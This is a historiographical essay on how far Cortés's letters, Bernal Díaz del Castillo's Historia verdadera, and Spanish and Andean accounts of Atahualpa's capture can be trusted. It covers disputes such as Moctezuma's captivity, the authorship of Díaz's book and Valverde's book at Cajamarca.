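Cortés's version of Moctezuma's speech may still preserve part of a real one. In the Nahua version, Moctezuma speaks in the style of Nahua courtly oratory, in which a great man showed his rank by humbling himself before a guest. He does not mention Charles V or vassals. If a real speech lies behind both versions, it was probably a lavish welcome, and Cortés or his interpreters took "this is your house" literally. Elliott suggests that Cortés may also have used a local prophecy he heard on the march, since Díaz reports one from Tlaxcala.

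### Was Moctezuma a prisoner?

By his own account, Cortés decided to seize Moctezuma six days after entering the city. He explained to the king that Spaniards were "somewhat touchy and importunate", and that if they annoyed Moctezuma, he could destroy them so completely that no memory of them would remain. His pretext was that Qualpopoca, a lord on the coast, had killed two Spaniards, and people there said that Moctezuma had ordered it. Cortés posted guards in the streets, went to the palace and talked Moctezuma into moving to the Spanish quarters until the truth came out. When Qualpopoca arrived, Cortés had him and his companions burned in a public square and kept Moctezuma in irons for part of that day.

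After that the captivity becomes very odd. Moctezuma goes on governing. He visits his country houses with five or six Spaniards and at least three thousand of his own men. He sends out parties to show the Spaniards his gold mines, has a map of the coast painted for them, and sets up a plantation for Charles with two thousand cacao plants. Cortés often offers to release him, but Moctezuma always prefers to stay.

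Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), argues that Cortés largely invented this early captivity. On his reading, the Spaniards spent the winter as Moctezuma's guests, in a city where he could have had them killed at any time, and seized him only when relations broke down in 1520. Cortés's own details support this argument, since five or six guards could not have held a man against three thousand followers. The motive is also plain, because the captivity serves the same legal purpose as the speeches. If Moctezuma had submitted and was in Cortés's custody, Charles had actually possessed Mexico for several months before the revolt. In the Second Letter, Cortés reminds the king of a vow he says he made in the missing letter of 1519, to have Moctezuma "prisoner, or dead, or subject to the Royal Crown". He wrote that reminder in October 1520, after Moctezuma's death, when he could claim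 to have achieved all three.

Still, a good deal of testimony supports the arrest of Moctezuma. Díaz and Andrés de Tapia, who were both in Tenochtitlan, describe it, and so does Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who later testified against Cortés. The Florentine Codex places the seizure even earlier, on the day the Spaniards reached the palace. Elliott doubts the speeches but treats the arrest on 14 November as a fact, and MacNutt condemned Cortés for putting Moctezuma in irons. The size of Moctezuma's escort doesn't rule out an arrest, because guards too few to defeat a crowd could still have killed him, and his nobles may have known it. Cortés mentions that the nobles wept as they carried him to the Spanish quarters.

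These witnesses are less independent than they look. All wrote after the Second Letter was in print, and the Spaniards among them, including Cortés's enemies, held rewards that depended on the conquest having been lawful. Even so, Vázquez de Tapia had no wish to flatter Cortés, and the Codex differs from the letter on the date, which counts against simple copying. Restall makes a strong case that Moctezuma was not a contented prisoner who ran an empire on Charles's behalf, but a weaker one that he was not captive at all before 1520. The Spaniards may well have begun as guests who watched their host closely and ended as his jailers. If so, 14 November is too exact a date for the start of his captivity, and nobody can now say when the change came.

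### The ships

In the Second Letter, Cortés wrote that Velázquez's friends and others wanted to leave, and that he therefore had his ships beached "on the pretext that they were unseaworthy". The famous story that he burned them so that his men had to conquer or die is unreliable. No eyewitness mentions a fire. Elliott found what may be the first written version of the burning in a flattering dedication to Cortés from 1546, a quarter of a century after the event, in which the humanist Francisco Cervantes de Salazar compared him to Alexander and Caesar. When Cervantes de Salazar later wrote a chronicle of the conquest, he dropped the fire and had the ships beached.

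It is harder to establish who made the decision. Cortés takes sole credit. Díaz and Andrés de Tapia say the company talked it over first, and Díaz adds that Cortés did not want to have to pay the owners himself. The earliest testimony is from the two envoys, Puertocarrero and Montejo, who were questioned at La Coruña on 29 April 1520, six months before Cortés wrote. They said the ships' captains had proposed scrapping all but three of the vessels as unsound. But the envoys were Cortés's agents, and it suited him then to have the destruction look like a sensible precaution that others had suggested.

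The envoys may not have seen the beaching, either, because they had probably sailed by then. Cortés says that he was at Cempoala, about to march inland, eight or ten days after the beaching, and he marched on 16 August, which points to a date in late July or early August. MacNutt, however, places the whole affair in the six days before the envoys sailed.

The Mexican historian Manuel Orozco y Berra thought that Cortés had the idea of putting the ships out of use and arranged for the pilots to bring it to him as their own. This would fit his conduct at Veracruz and make every witness right, but there is no direct evidence for it. The sources do indicate that Cortés wanted the ships out of use, that some of his men agreed or went along, and that the story he told depended on whether he expected to be charged for the ships or rewarded.

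### How to use the letters

The letters are excellent evidence of what Cortés wanted the king to believe, and when. They are also good evidence for his route and many dates, because hundreds of men had made the same journey and some of them wanted to discredit him. They cannot establish what Moctezuma meant or that he ceded anything. Cortés's explanations of his own violence, such as the killings at Cholula, need support from another source.

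What Cortés left out also needs checking. He told the king that he had punished four conspirators at Veracruz "according to justice", but not that he had hanged two of them and had another's feet cut off, as MacNutt's notes record. From the Second Letter onwards, as Valero Silva observes, he let almost nobody else speak to the king, and he generally wrote "I" where he meant the army.

That habit makes his mentions of other people more valuable. He had good reason to keep the credit for himself, yet he reports that the lords of Cempoala advised him to go through Tlaxcala, and that he followed their advice over that of Moctezuma's subjects. He also reports that when he went out to burn villages in Tlaxcala, he took seven hundred indigenous allies along with his horsemen and a hundred Spanish foot soldiers.

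## How far to trust Bernal Díaz del Castillo

Bernal Díaz del Castillo served under Cortés as an ordinary soldier, and he wrote "we" where Cortés usually wrote "I". His *Historia verdadera de la conquista de la Nueva España* ("True History of the Conquest ...") is more than twice as long as Cortés's five letters to the king combined. Historians have long used it to check those letters and fill their gaps. But Díaz began writing about thirty years after the siege of Tenochtitlan, and he had read other men's histories by the time he finished.

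### A veteran in Guatemala

Encyclopedia.com's entry *Díaz del Castillo, Bernal (c. 1495–1584)* gives his birthplace as Medina del Campo, in Castile. He crossed to Darién, on the isthmus of Panama, in 1514, and by his own account joined the voyages of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba (1517) and Juan de Grijalva (1518) to the Mexican coast before sailing with Cortés. After the war he received several encomiendas in Guatemala. His birth year is a guess. Díaz mentions his age several times but, as León-Portilla (2020) points out, never makes clear when he was born.

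Leonetti's *De nuevo sobre la Historia verdadera de la conquista* (2013) dates the start of Díaz's work on the *Historia verdadera* to about 1552 or 1553, once he had settled in Guatemala for good. He was making a fair copy in 1568. A copy went to Spain by 1575, and he probably kept correcting his own draft until he died. By Díaz's count, only five of the 550 men who had left Cuba with Cortés were still alive in New Spain in 1568, so hardly anyone was left to correct him.

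The book survives in three versions:

- The Guatemala manuscript is a working draft, with deletions and insertions from different periods. Scribes wrote most of it. Carmelo Sáenz de Santamaría, who edited the text, distinguished three types of handwriting and attributed one of them, on eleven leaves, to Díaz himself. Leonetti considers the signature an obvious imitation.
- The Alegría manuscript, now in Madrid, is a fair copy that his son Francisco made from the draft in about 1605. The family altered some passages to prepare the book for the press.
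- The first edition, which the friar Alonso Remón published in Madrid in 1632, came from the copy that had gone to Spain and is now lost. Remón belonged to the Mercedarian order, and the printed text plays up the part of the Mercedarians, especially Cortés's chaplain Bartolomé de Olmedo.

The full text of the Guatemala manuscript was not printed until 1904 (Rodilla León 2013, *Novela sobre la paternidad de un manuscrito mestizado*), so earlier historians had to rely on Remón's version. The differences matter when a claim depends on a single sentence. If both the draft and the 1632 edition have the sentence, it was probably in the text by 1575. If only one does, a son or a friar may have added it.

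### What he wanted from the book

Díaz writes that he was already writing his own account when he came across Gómara's life of Cortés. Its polish made him ashamed of his own rough words, and he stopped. Then he read on, decided that the book was full of falsehoods, and resumed writing. He complained mainly that Gómara gave Cortés credit for what the whole company had done. He also suspected a bribe, because Gómara had dedicated the book to Cortés's son rather than to the king.

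Díaz's quarrel with Gómara makes him a useful witness against the cult of Cortés. But Leonetti cites two editors of Díaz, Ángel Delgado Gómez and Guillermo Serés, who think he took the plan of his chapters from Gómara. Where the two books agree on the order of events, they may therefore count as only one source.

Díaz also wanted to be rewarded. He asked Charles V for favours in 1552 and Philip II in 1558 and 1567, and Serés thinks the history itself began as an account for a probanza. In the book he claims rewards for all the "true conquerors", who had won New Spain at their own cost. That gave him a reason to credit other Spaniards but not the Tlaxcalans. In a late prologue he adds that he has nothing to leave his children except his history. But Alonso de Zorita, a judge who knew him in Guatemala in the 1550s, wrote that Díaz had a good encomienda. The plea of poverty may not be Díaz's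 own, since his son Francisco may have drafted that prologue.

His other opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, the Dominican friar who accused the conquerors of slaughtering peaceful peoples and campaigned against the encomienda. Díaz lived on his encomiendas, so defending the conquest as just also protected his income. He names Las Casas when he disputes the friar's account of Cholula. Yet he wrote to Las Casas in 1558, when he was looking for help with his claims.

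### Did Cortés write it?

In 2013 the French anthropologist Christian Duverger caused a stir by arguing that Díaz had put his name to a book Cortés wrote in secret. He summarises the case in *Cortés escritor*. If he is right, four apparent witnesses would be reduced to one. He pointed out in an interview for Granduque José's *Duas imagens de Hernán Cortés* (2014) that Cortés would be the source behind his own letters, Díaz, Gómara and the chronicler Cervantes de Salazar.

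Duverger found no document that mentions Díaz before his marriage in 1544, when he was about fifty. Cortés never names him, the other chroniclers don't describe him as taking part in the conquest, and he is not among the 544 men who signed the army's letter to Charles V in October 1520.

But there are earlier papers. Blasco (2019), in *La graciosa y gratuita disputa sobre la autoría de la Historia verdadera*, lists encomienda documents from 1527 and 1528 and a probanza from 1539. Duverger distrusts such papers because, as Leonetti reports, he thinks Díaz's heirs collected copies of supposed originals to support their property claims. Martínez Martínez, in *Bernal Díaz del Castillo*, has since recovered a lawsuit containing three of Díaz's own petitions, as well as the probanza he made in March 1539. Cortés's failure to name Díaz, a common soldier, means little because he left out nearly everyone.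 The missing signature is stronger evidence, but at most it counts against Díaz's having been with the army that autumn, and it gives no reason to think that Cortés wrote the book.

Duverger also believes Díaz was probably illiterate. In his 1552 letter Díaz asked the king to excuse his clumsy words because he was not a *letrado*, and his wife could not sign her name. Leonetti replies that a *letrado* was a man with a learned education, often a lawyer, and that women's schooling lagged behind men's. Duverger suggests that scribes wrote Díaz's letters, which would explain why the handwriting varies. If so, the match between those letters and the eleven leaves of the Guatemala manuscript proves less than it seems to. But Martínez Martínez cites other documents showing that Díaz could write and even acted as an *escribano*, a clerk or notary.

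The book's learning also needs explaining. Díaz refers to Homer, to Jugurtha, king of Numidia, and to the seven consulships of the Roman general Marius, and he argues with Gómara, whose book the crown had banned. Rodilla León finds that he often presents such references as hearsay. He compares Cortés's house to the labyrinth of Crete, "as they say", and attributes a comparison with Ulysses to some soldiers. Books also reached America despite the bans. Colonists were not supposed to import fiction, yet five copies of *Don Quixote* arrived in Mexico in September 1605. Marius's consulships are harder to explain as common talk, but a town councillor who spent decades writing a book could have borrowed another or asked a priest. Díaz says he lent his manuscript to two university graduates.

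Duverger's best observation is about how much the narrator knows. Díaz listens at doors, reads Cortés's mail and reports conversations with Moctezuma word for word. Leonetti thinks Díaz is a veteran exaggerating his own importance when he claims that Cortés regularly asked his advice, and the same explanation can account for most of the rest. Duverger's observation is also a good reason to distrust the speeches, whoever wrote them.

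After ruling out Díaz as the author, Duverger counted only twelve other men in the army who could read and write, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Cortés*, and eliminated them one by one until only Cortés remained. The crown had banned Cortés's letters in 1527, and Duverger sees a gap in Cortés's biography between 1543 and 1546, when he was living in Valladolid. On this theory, Cortés dictated the official version to Gómara and then wrote the soldier's angry reply himself. One of his sons took the manuscript to Mexico. After the family's conspiracy against the crown failed in the 1560s, someone carried it to Guatemala, where Díaz and his son claimed it as their own.

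Although Pascual Soto is a friend of Duverger's and shares some of his doubts about Díaz, he objects in *Los estigmas de Bernal Díaz del Castillo* (2013) that no document even hints at that journey. The dates are a worse problem. Zorita recalled that while he was a judge in Guatemala, between 1553 and 1556, Díaz told him he was writing a history and showed him part of it. In June 1563, testifying for Pedro de Alvarado's daughter, Díaz swore that he had written about these events in "a memorial of the wars". Both statements came before the conspiracy collapsed in 1566. In 1569 he referred the court to "his chronicle and account".

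Duverger distrusts Zorita's statement, thinks the memorial was a different, shorter text, and reads the words of 1569 as meaning only that Díaz owned a manuscript. Any one of these readings might be right, but his theory holds only if all three are.

Blasco tried a different kind of test, which the Royal Spanish Academy published in its bulletin. He cut Díaz's book and Cortés's letters into pieces of 20,000 words and added works by Gómara, Las Casas, Cervantes de Salazar and others for comparison. A program then found the thousand most common words in the collection. Many are words like "and" or "that", which people use without thinking. For each text, the program calculated how many standard deviations each word's frequency was above or below the average. The basic measure of distance between two texts, called Delta, is the average difference between their scores across all the words. Blasco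 used a version that gives more weight to the most frequent words. The program then drew a tree that grouped the texts closest to each other.

Blasco grouped texts by their use of a thousand common words. Every piece of the *Historia verdadera* fell on one branch of the resulting tree, and Cortés and the other chroniclers fell on another. When Blasco added Díaz's sworn testimony for Alvarado's daughter, it fell on the same branch as the *Historia verdadera*. He also counted stock phrases and found that *en aquella sazón* ("at that time") occurs 246 times in Díaz and never in Cortés's letters. Duverger, who thinks Cortés wrote the book, supposes that he invented a few verbal habits for his soldier. Cortés could have done that, but he could hardly have controlled his use of a thousand common words through a book of nearly 390,000 words.

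The test is better at excluding Cortés as the author than at proving that Díaz was. The testimony that links Díaz to the book is only a few leaves long and consists of answers to set questions, written down by a notary. The type of document may also affect the result, because Cortés's shorter letters grouped separately from his long reports. Blasco thinks someone else may have drafted the shorter letters. He also found faint signs of a second writer in the last part of the *Historia verdadera*. The test did not separate the Veracruz council's letter of 1519 from the four that Cortés signed, which fits Elliott's view that Cortés largely dictated it.

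Cortés almost certainly did not write the *Historia verdadera*. Díaz very probably did, with scribes to help him and relatives who made changes afterwards.

### Testing his memory

Díaz proudly claimed to have reached Mexico twice before Cortés did. Yet Martínez Martínez notes that his probanza of March 1539, a record of his services to the Crown, does not mention the voyage with Grijalva, and the historian Henry Wagner concluded in 1942 that Díaz had not gone on it. The omission is fairly strong evidence that he did not go, because a voyage of discovery was a good service to claim.

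By 1569 Díaz was swearing that he had made both early voyages, but he referred the court to his book for details, so his testimony does not independently confirm it. Neither does the royal chronicler Antonio de Herrera, who drew on Díaz for his account of the first two expeditions. Díaz or his lawyer may have forgotten to mention the Grijalva voyage in 1539, but his account of it still needs support from other sources.

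On other points his petitions and his book agree. In 1552 he told Charles V that he had served for more than 38 years, which puts the start of his service at about 1514, when, according to his book, he crossed to Darién. Both statements are his own, so they show only that he told the same story over time.

Bernal Díaz also confused Champotón, on the coast of Campeche, where the Maya badly beat Hernández de Córdoba's men, with Potonchán, on the coast of Tabasco, where Cortés won a battle. Many later historians made the same mistake, and some probably took it from him.

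The remains of buildings at Ixtacamaxtitlán also contradict Díaz on skull racks and military equipment, according to a comparison by the archaeologist David Carballo that Dyck reports. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Carballo says the Spaniards set out for Tlaxcala from this town. Cortés wrote in his Second Letter, in a passage reproduced as *Cortes receives gold from caciques*, that the lord's house stood on a high hill, with a walled fortress larger than any in half of Spain.

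Buildings are probably better evidence about the skull racks than about the equipment, because large racks often stood on masonry platforms, which last, whereas cotton armour and wooden weapons rot. People still live in the town, though, so later building may have destroyed some traces. Díaz could be wrong without having lied, since he had seen great skull racks in Tenochtitlan and, more than thirty years later, could easily have placed one in a town he had passed through on the way there.

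Excavation supports Díaz's account that Spanish prisoners were sacrificed. At Zultépec, a town allied with the Mexica, archaeologists have found the remains of people from a Spanish convoy whom the inhabitants captured and killed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the excavator, Enrique Martínez Vargas, cited Díaz's statement that the Aztecs sprinkled the blood of sacrificed Spaniards on images of their gods. According to Mexico News Daily, both Díaz and Cortés's Third Letter refer to the Spanish attack on the town in revenge, probably in March 1521. Although Díaz could have learned of the attack from Cortés's letter, the bones independently confirm the killings. They do not show what the priests did with the blood.

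### What to use him for

Díaz is most reliable on things an ordinary soldier could see, or that veterans went on discussing for years. The phrases Blasco counted give an idea of Díaz's interests. Díaz writes "a soldier called" 128 times. He says 98 times that someone died a natural death and 68 times that someone died in another's hands, and he admits eight times that he can't remember a name.

Díaz is a good source for the hunger, wounds and night watches of camp life, and for the quarrels over gold. He describes soldiers who suspected Cortés of hiding treasure and who, after the siege, wrote mocking verses on the white walls of his house in Coyoacán. Díaz felt cheated and may have exaggerated these scenes, but they didn't help him portray the company as loyal and deserving of the king's thanks. He also admits, as petitioners to the king seldom did, that he was afraid before every battle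 after he had watched the Mexica sacrifice his comrades.

The speeches, figures for enemy armies and exact sequence of events in Díaz's account all need support from another source. If he heard Moctezuma at all, he heard him through two interpreters, and he wrote the words down decades later. He may have followed Gómara for the sequence of events. His account can't confirm what Moctezuma conceded to Cortés, but it is good evidence that Cortés's men argued with him and did not always believe him.

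## Spanish and Andean accounts of Atahualpa's capture

Francisco Pizarro could not write, and Peru has no equivalent of Cortés's letters to the king. Historians of Atahualpa's capture at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 depend on accounts by several of Pizarro's companions and by later Andean writers, none of whom witnessed it. In the usual version, a Dominican friar, Vicente de Valverde, spoke to Atahualpa in the square and gave him a book, which Atahualpa threw on the ground. Spaniards hidden in the surrounding buildings then rushed out and seized him.

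### The Spanish witnesses

| Writer | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hernando Pizarro | November 1533 | Francisco's brother and captain, taking the king's share of the gold to Spain |
| Cristóbal de Mena | April 1534 | Member of the company, who published anonymously in Seville |
| Francisco de Xerez | July 1534 | Francisco Pizarro's secretary |
| Miguel de Estete | About 1535 | Member of the company, who also reported on Hernando's march to the coast |
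| Juan Ruiz de Arce | About 1543 | Veteran, writing for his heirs |
| Pedro Pizarro | 1571 | Younger kinsman of Francisco |
| Diego de Trujillo | 1571 | Veteran, writing almost forty years after the event |

Hernando told the judges in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* that he was writing because other travellers from Peru were giving inconsistent accounts. Markham, who translated Xerez in *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, says that Xerez wrote on the spot and on his master's orders. Xerez landed in Seville on 3 July 1534 and published his book within weeks. His book is the official account, and it is boastful. Seed (1991), in *Failing to Marvel*, quotes the prologue, where Xerez ranks the Spaniards above the Romans, who had larger armies and paid their soldiers.

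The three earliest reports are probably more independent of each other than most Spanish accounts of Mexico are. Hernando wrote before Mena or Xerez had published, and Mena's book came out before Xerez reached Spain. But all three men had spent months in the same camp and must have gone over the story many times. Later writers add less than they seem to. For instance, the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo took his account of the book from Xerez.

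Pedro Pizarro and Trujillo had decades to hear other people's versions before they wrote. Anyone who quotes Pedro should also check the edition, because up to eight printings of his *Relación del descubrimiento y conquista de los Reinos del Piru* followed a spurious copy before a modern editor restored the text.

Calling these men eyewitnesses raises a more basic problem, because by Xerez's own account every Spaniard except a sentry was out of sight when Atahualpa arrived. Markham notes that only an interpreter and one soldier, Hernando de Aldana, went forward with Valverde. The others may have seen the book thrown, but they can hardly have followed the conversation. What they report of it probably came from Valverde or his two companions, so the seven writers may be repeating only one or two people's versions of what was said.

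### Was it an ambush?

Xerez, Francisco Pizarro's secretary, praises his employer for devising the whole plan. In his account, Francisco had the men arm themselves secretly indoors and keep the horses saddled. He divided the horsemen among three captains, had the guns aimed at the plain, posted men in the streets leading to the square, and kept twenty with him to take Atahualpa alive. Nobody was to come out until the guns fired. Hernando, a captain, agrees that his brother placed the troops, but praises himself for arranging the signal with the captain of artillery. Both accounts put the preparations before Atahualpa entered the square, so what he did with the book cannot have been the reason for them.

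Hernando and Xerez both describe the plan as a precaution, but their accounts of the afternoon make this hard to accept. Hernando says the men were to stay mounted until Atahualpa's intentions were clear, and Xerez says the sentries were to give the alarm if they saw treachery. According to Hernando, Atahualpa stopped a short way outside the town and sent word that it was late and he would come in the morning. Francisco begged him to come at once, saying he was waiting to have supper with him. Xerez also says that Francisco sent a Spaniard to fetch Atahualpa towards sunset. The Spaniards may have feared a night attack, but a commander thinking only of defence would hardly have pressed a large force to come inside the walls.

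Xerez argues that Atahualpa was the treacherous one. The Spanish messenger reported that the men in front had slings and stones hidden under padded cotton tunics. Hernando also mentions small darts and slings under their shirts, but says the men who entered the square were otherwise unarmed because Atahualpa had left his armed troops behind. An anonymous manuscript that Markham quotes instead says the men carried their weapons openly, with three hundred young men holding bows, a thousand holding pikes hardened in the fire, and others holding hammers of copper and silver.

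These descriptions can't all be right, but the weapons had little effect. Xerez admits that no Indian raised a hand against a Spaniard. Hernando says the Indians were unarmed and so were defeated without danger to any Christian. The only Spanish injury either man mentions is a cut on Francisco's hand, which he received while protecting Atahualpa from Spanish soldiers. Hernando adds that a Christian made the cut. Both men wanted the victory to look glorious and lawful. Because these admissions made it look less so, they deserve more trust than the claim about a plot.

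The Spaniards had weak evidence for their belief that Atahualpa meant to kill them. On the march they tortured local people, who said that he was waiting in the mountains to fight. The company then found nobody in the mountain passes, where Hernando concedes that defenders could very easily have stopped them. Markham observes that Hernando mentions using torture three times in the letter and was told lies each time. Hernando also writes that Atahualpa's messengers warned some servant girls, their relatives, to run away before the attack. The girls may have said so, but the story had passed through several people and at least one language before he wrote it down.

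Fear could also make an ordinary ceremony look like a threat. Xerez saw an Inca captain climb the small fort by the square and raise his lance twice, as if to give a signal. Hernando says about a dozen men planted a banner there to take possession. Markham thought the banner was probably the royal standard, like the flag at Windsor Castle.

### The requerimiento

In 1512 or 1513 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drew up the *requerimiento*, a demand that captains such as Cortés had to read out through an interpreter before they attacked. It stated that God had put the pope over all humanity, that a pope had granted the listeners' lands to the Spanish crown, and that they must accept the authority of both pope and crown. They would remain free if they accepted, but if they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and the deaths would be their own fault. The historian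 Lewis Hanke, whom Seed quotes, described captains who read it to trees and empty huts, or muttered it into their beards outside sleeping villages.

Charles V repeated the rule in a decree of 17 November 1526, and refusing Christianity outright was one of the grounds that could make a conquest lawful. *Atahualpa y el libro* (Mac Cormack 1988) argues that every historian of the conquest of Peru wrote with this rule in mind, either to accuse the conquerors or to excuse them. Throwing a holy book on the ground was a clear refusal even without translation, but Xerez also mentions the interpreter, and Mac Cormack thinks he did so to show that Atahualpa knew what he was rejecting. In Xerez's account, Francisco then tells the captive Atahualpa that God had humbled him for bringing so great an army and throwing down God's word.

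It is doubtful that Valverde delivered the full text of the Requerimiento. In Hernando's version, he says that the governor is waiting and that he has come to teach the faith to Atahualpa's people if they want to be Christians. Mena and Xerez have him speak of friendship and the things of God. In Ruiz de Arce's account, Atahualpa demands his property back, and Valverde replies that God does not command that, but that we should love one another. Trujillo remembered Valverde explaining that God's words were in the book, and Pedro Pizarro remembered him reading from it as he preached. In the passages Mac Cormack collects, the pope and the emperor first appear in Gómara's history of 1552, twenty years after the event. Estete does have the friar ask Pizarro why he is wasting time on courtesies and "requirements", which may mean the legal text or just requests. The early reports fit a short sermon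 with an invitation to supper better than they fit Seed's presumption that Valverde read the document to Atahualpa.

Some Spaniards rejected the justification. Pedro Cieza de León, who questioned men who had been at Cajamarca, thought that Atahualpa could not have understood the book unless someone had explained it differently, and he found no just cause for war there. Miguel Cabello Valboa later remarked that every day God forgave much worse sins than dropping a book.

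### The book and the signal

Mena says that Valverde handed over the book expecting Atahualpa to kiss it, as Catholics did with a service book, but Atahualpa threw it over his people. In Xerez's version, Atahualpa could not open the book, and when Valverde reached out to help, Atahualpa hit him on the arm. Atahualpa then opened it himself and flung it five or six paces, without marvelling at the letters and paper as other Indians had done. Estete says instead that Atahualpa leafed through it and admired the writing. Ruiz de Arce thought Atahualpa was making fun of Valverde. Writers also disagree over whether the book was a Bible or a breviary, the prayer book priests used every day. Both would have been in Latin, and Mac Cormack points out that Pizarro and his men could not read Latin either.

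Five of these writers, Hernando, Mena, Xerez, Estete and Ruiz de Arce, say that Atahualpa demanded the return of what the Spaniards had taken on their march. This is the best-supported of his reported statements. It reflects badly on the Spaniards and gives him a reason for anger unrelated to religion. Xerez evidently saw that it made the Spaniards look bad, because in his account Valverde replies that some Indians had taken the cloth without the governor's knowledge.

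The story that Atahualpa held up the book and expected it to talk has much weaker support. Mac Cormack credits it to Gómara, in whose account Atahualpa complains that the book says nothing to him. Agustín de Zárate, a royal accountant who had worked in Peru, elaborated the idea in 1555. Mac Cormack suggests that these were literate men imagining how writing must look to someone who had never seen it. They could draw on Spanish stories about servants in the Caribbean who carried letters at the end of a stick because they thought the paper had a spirit in it.

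According to Mena, Valverde came back shouting to the Christians to come out against these enemy dogs who rejected the things of God. Hernando writes that Valverde told Francisco there was no time to lose. In the anonymous manuscript, he urges Francisco to attack and says, "I absolve you." In Xerez's account, Valverde merely reports what happened, and Francisco makes the decision. Francisco walks into the crowd with four men, seizes Atahualpa by the arm and shouts "Santiago", the Spanish war cry, and the guns fire only after that. Hernando says the guns fired before his brother went in. Xerez's sequence makes a better story about Francisco, but Hernando's fits the plan that both men describe. Valverde very likely did call for an attack, since Spaniards who approved of it say he did, but the order to fire came from the Pizarros.

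### Andean and mestizo versions

Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard and skilled Quechua interpreter, finished his history of the Incas in 1551. His wife, an Inca noblewoman, had belonged to Atahualpa's household, and he learned much of his history from her relatives. His chapters on the conquest were first published in 1987. In his version, the interpreter tells Atahualpa that the friar is a son of the Sun and that the book says so. Atahualpa, who claimed the same descent, answers that he is one too and throws the book away. Betanzos wrote only nineteen years after the capture and had access to people who had known Atahualpa, but they wanted him remembered as a dignified ruler. As an interpreter, Betanzos was also likely to notice another interpreter's mistakes.

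Titu Cusi Yupanqui ruled the independent Inca state at Vilcabamba and dictated his account to a priest in 1570. He was bargaining with the crown and wanted it to recognise him as Peru's legitimate native lord, ahead of the heirs of Atahualpa and Huascar. He says that Atahualpa, whom he calls his uncle, offered a Spaniard a drink in a golden cup and was furious when the Spaniard poured it out. Two Spaniards then showed Atahualpa a letter or a book ("I don't know what", says Titu Cusi), which they said was the writing of God and the king. Atahualpa threw it down and told them to go away.

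Seed reads this as a deliberate balance, in which each side throws something sacred to the other on the ground. That symmetry is suspicious, but a Spanish source supports the offer of a drink. Xerez says that when Hernando Pizarro and Hernando de Soto visited Atahualpa's camp the day before the capture, they tried to refuse maize beer by claiming to be fasting, but gave in when he pressed them. Women brought it in golden vessels. This matches the offer and the reluctance in Titu Cusi's account, which Xerez had no reason to support. Xerez doesn't mention anyone pouring the beer away, but he had good reason to leave that out if one of the Spaniards did it.

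Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, an Andean noble whose family the Incas had defeated, addressed his illustrated chronicle of 1615 to Philip III. He argued that because the Andeans had offered Spain peace, the Spaniards could not claim to have won the country in a just war. In his account, Atahualpa sits on a throne and says that he worships only the Sun, which never dies, and his own gods. He asks who told the friar otherwise, and the friar answers that the book did. Atahualpa asks for the book so that it can tell him too, and throws it away when it is silent.

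Guaman Poma is a poor source for the capture itself but a much better one for what it meant to Andeans in his own time. Mac Cormack traces the argument about the Sun in Guaman Poma's account to Gómara or Zárate, so his account can't confirm theirs. He also puts Diego de Almagro in the square, though Almagro did not reach Cajamarca until the following year. Guaman Poma had worked as a translator for priests who were suppressing Andean religion, and he had watched Spaniards use documents to take people's land. Mac Cormack links that experience to the book that does not speak in Guaman Poma's account.

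Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, published his version from Andalusia in 1617. He dismisses as fables the claims that Atahualpa threw the book and that Valverde called for an attack. In his account, the two men have a long and courteous discussion until impatient soldiers start robbing the Incas. Valverde jumps up, drops the book and the cross, and begs the Spaniards to stop. The Jesuit Anello Oliva, who accepted this version, noticed that it cleared both Valverde and Atahualpa of blame.

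Garcilaso claimed to have used other conquistadors' reports, *quipus* (knotted cords on which Andean specialists kept records) from Cajamarca, and the true text of the friar Valverde's speech, which he thought he had found among the papers of the Jesuit Blas Valera. Nobody can check the quipus. The rest of his evidence conflicts with every early witness, including men who despised Atahualpa and had no reason to invent Valverde's haste.

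Garcilaso is more convincing on translation. He says the interpreter turned the Trinity into "three plus one", so that Atahualpa counted four gods. Garcilaso may have invented this detail, but he points to a catechism printed in Lima in 1585, whose translators had left the theological terms in Spanish. If trained priests could not find Quechua words for these terms after fifty years, a young man interpreting at Cajamarca had little chance. The Spaniards' own reports support him. After months in Atahualpa's company, Xerez still thought the previous emperor's name was "Cuzco", the name of the city, and Hernando made the same mistake.

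Another Andean historian of that generation, Juan de Santa Cruz Pachacuti Yamqui, included no book in his account of Cajamarca but put one in a much earlier episode. In it, a young man hands a large book to the old emperor Pachacuti, who ignores him. The young man then walks round a corner and disappears.

### How historians read the differences

Seed looks at where each writer begins, how he claims authority, and how he explains the fallen book. She does not ask what really happened, which she calls an impossible question. She argues that historians who rely on "eyewitnesses" really rely on the first people to write, who in 1532 were Europeans. Thousands of Andeans saw the capture, but none of them could publish an account in 1534. Spaniards may also have agreed because they shared assumptions.

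Her best case is Xerez's irritation that Atahualpa did not marvel at writing. Europeans told similar stories of amazed natives in Brazil in 1556, North Carolina in 1585, Delhi in 1817 and the South Pacific in 1836. Because the scene recurs in so many places, it is evidence about the Europeans who wrote it and their shared belief in the superiority of writing. But that belief does not explain everything the Spaniards agreed on, such as the report by five of them that Atahualpa accused them of theft.

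Seed and Mac Cormack differ over Garcilaso. Seed thinks he flattered his Spanish readers by blaming the Quechua language and a low-born interpreter, and that he offered no real resistance to the conquest. Mac Cormack gives him more credit because, in his account, Atahualpa is ready to learn and the Spaniards fail as teachers. Both readings have support in the text. Garcilaso was defending his mother's people, the Incas, to his father's people, the Spaniards, partly by looking down on other Andeans.

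Mac Cormack's main argument is that the versions changed as their writers' concerns changed. The first writers had to justify an attack. Once the conquest was secure, Spaniards wondered how people without books had understood writing, while Andeans used the scene to explain their own place under Spanish rule. She warns that the early versions are not necessarily truer than the later ones. That is fair about the meaning of the event, but the early writers still have an advantage on the facts, because Guaman Poma and other later writers took much of their material from printed Spanish histories.

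Lamana (2005), in *Beyond Exotization and Likeness*, asks why Atahualpa, who had an army, exposed himself to dangerous looters, and why the Spaniards, with their ambush ready, sent out a friar to talk. He argues that both sides had been improvising for weeks, each under its own political pressures, and that neither knew what the other was. Hernando's letter fits this well. In it, Atahualpa says within a day that he will come in the morning, then in the afternoon, then armed, then not until the next day, and then at once and unarmed. The Spaniards had a plan for the square, but they could not have planned for him to enter it that way.

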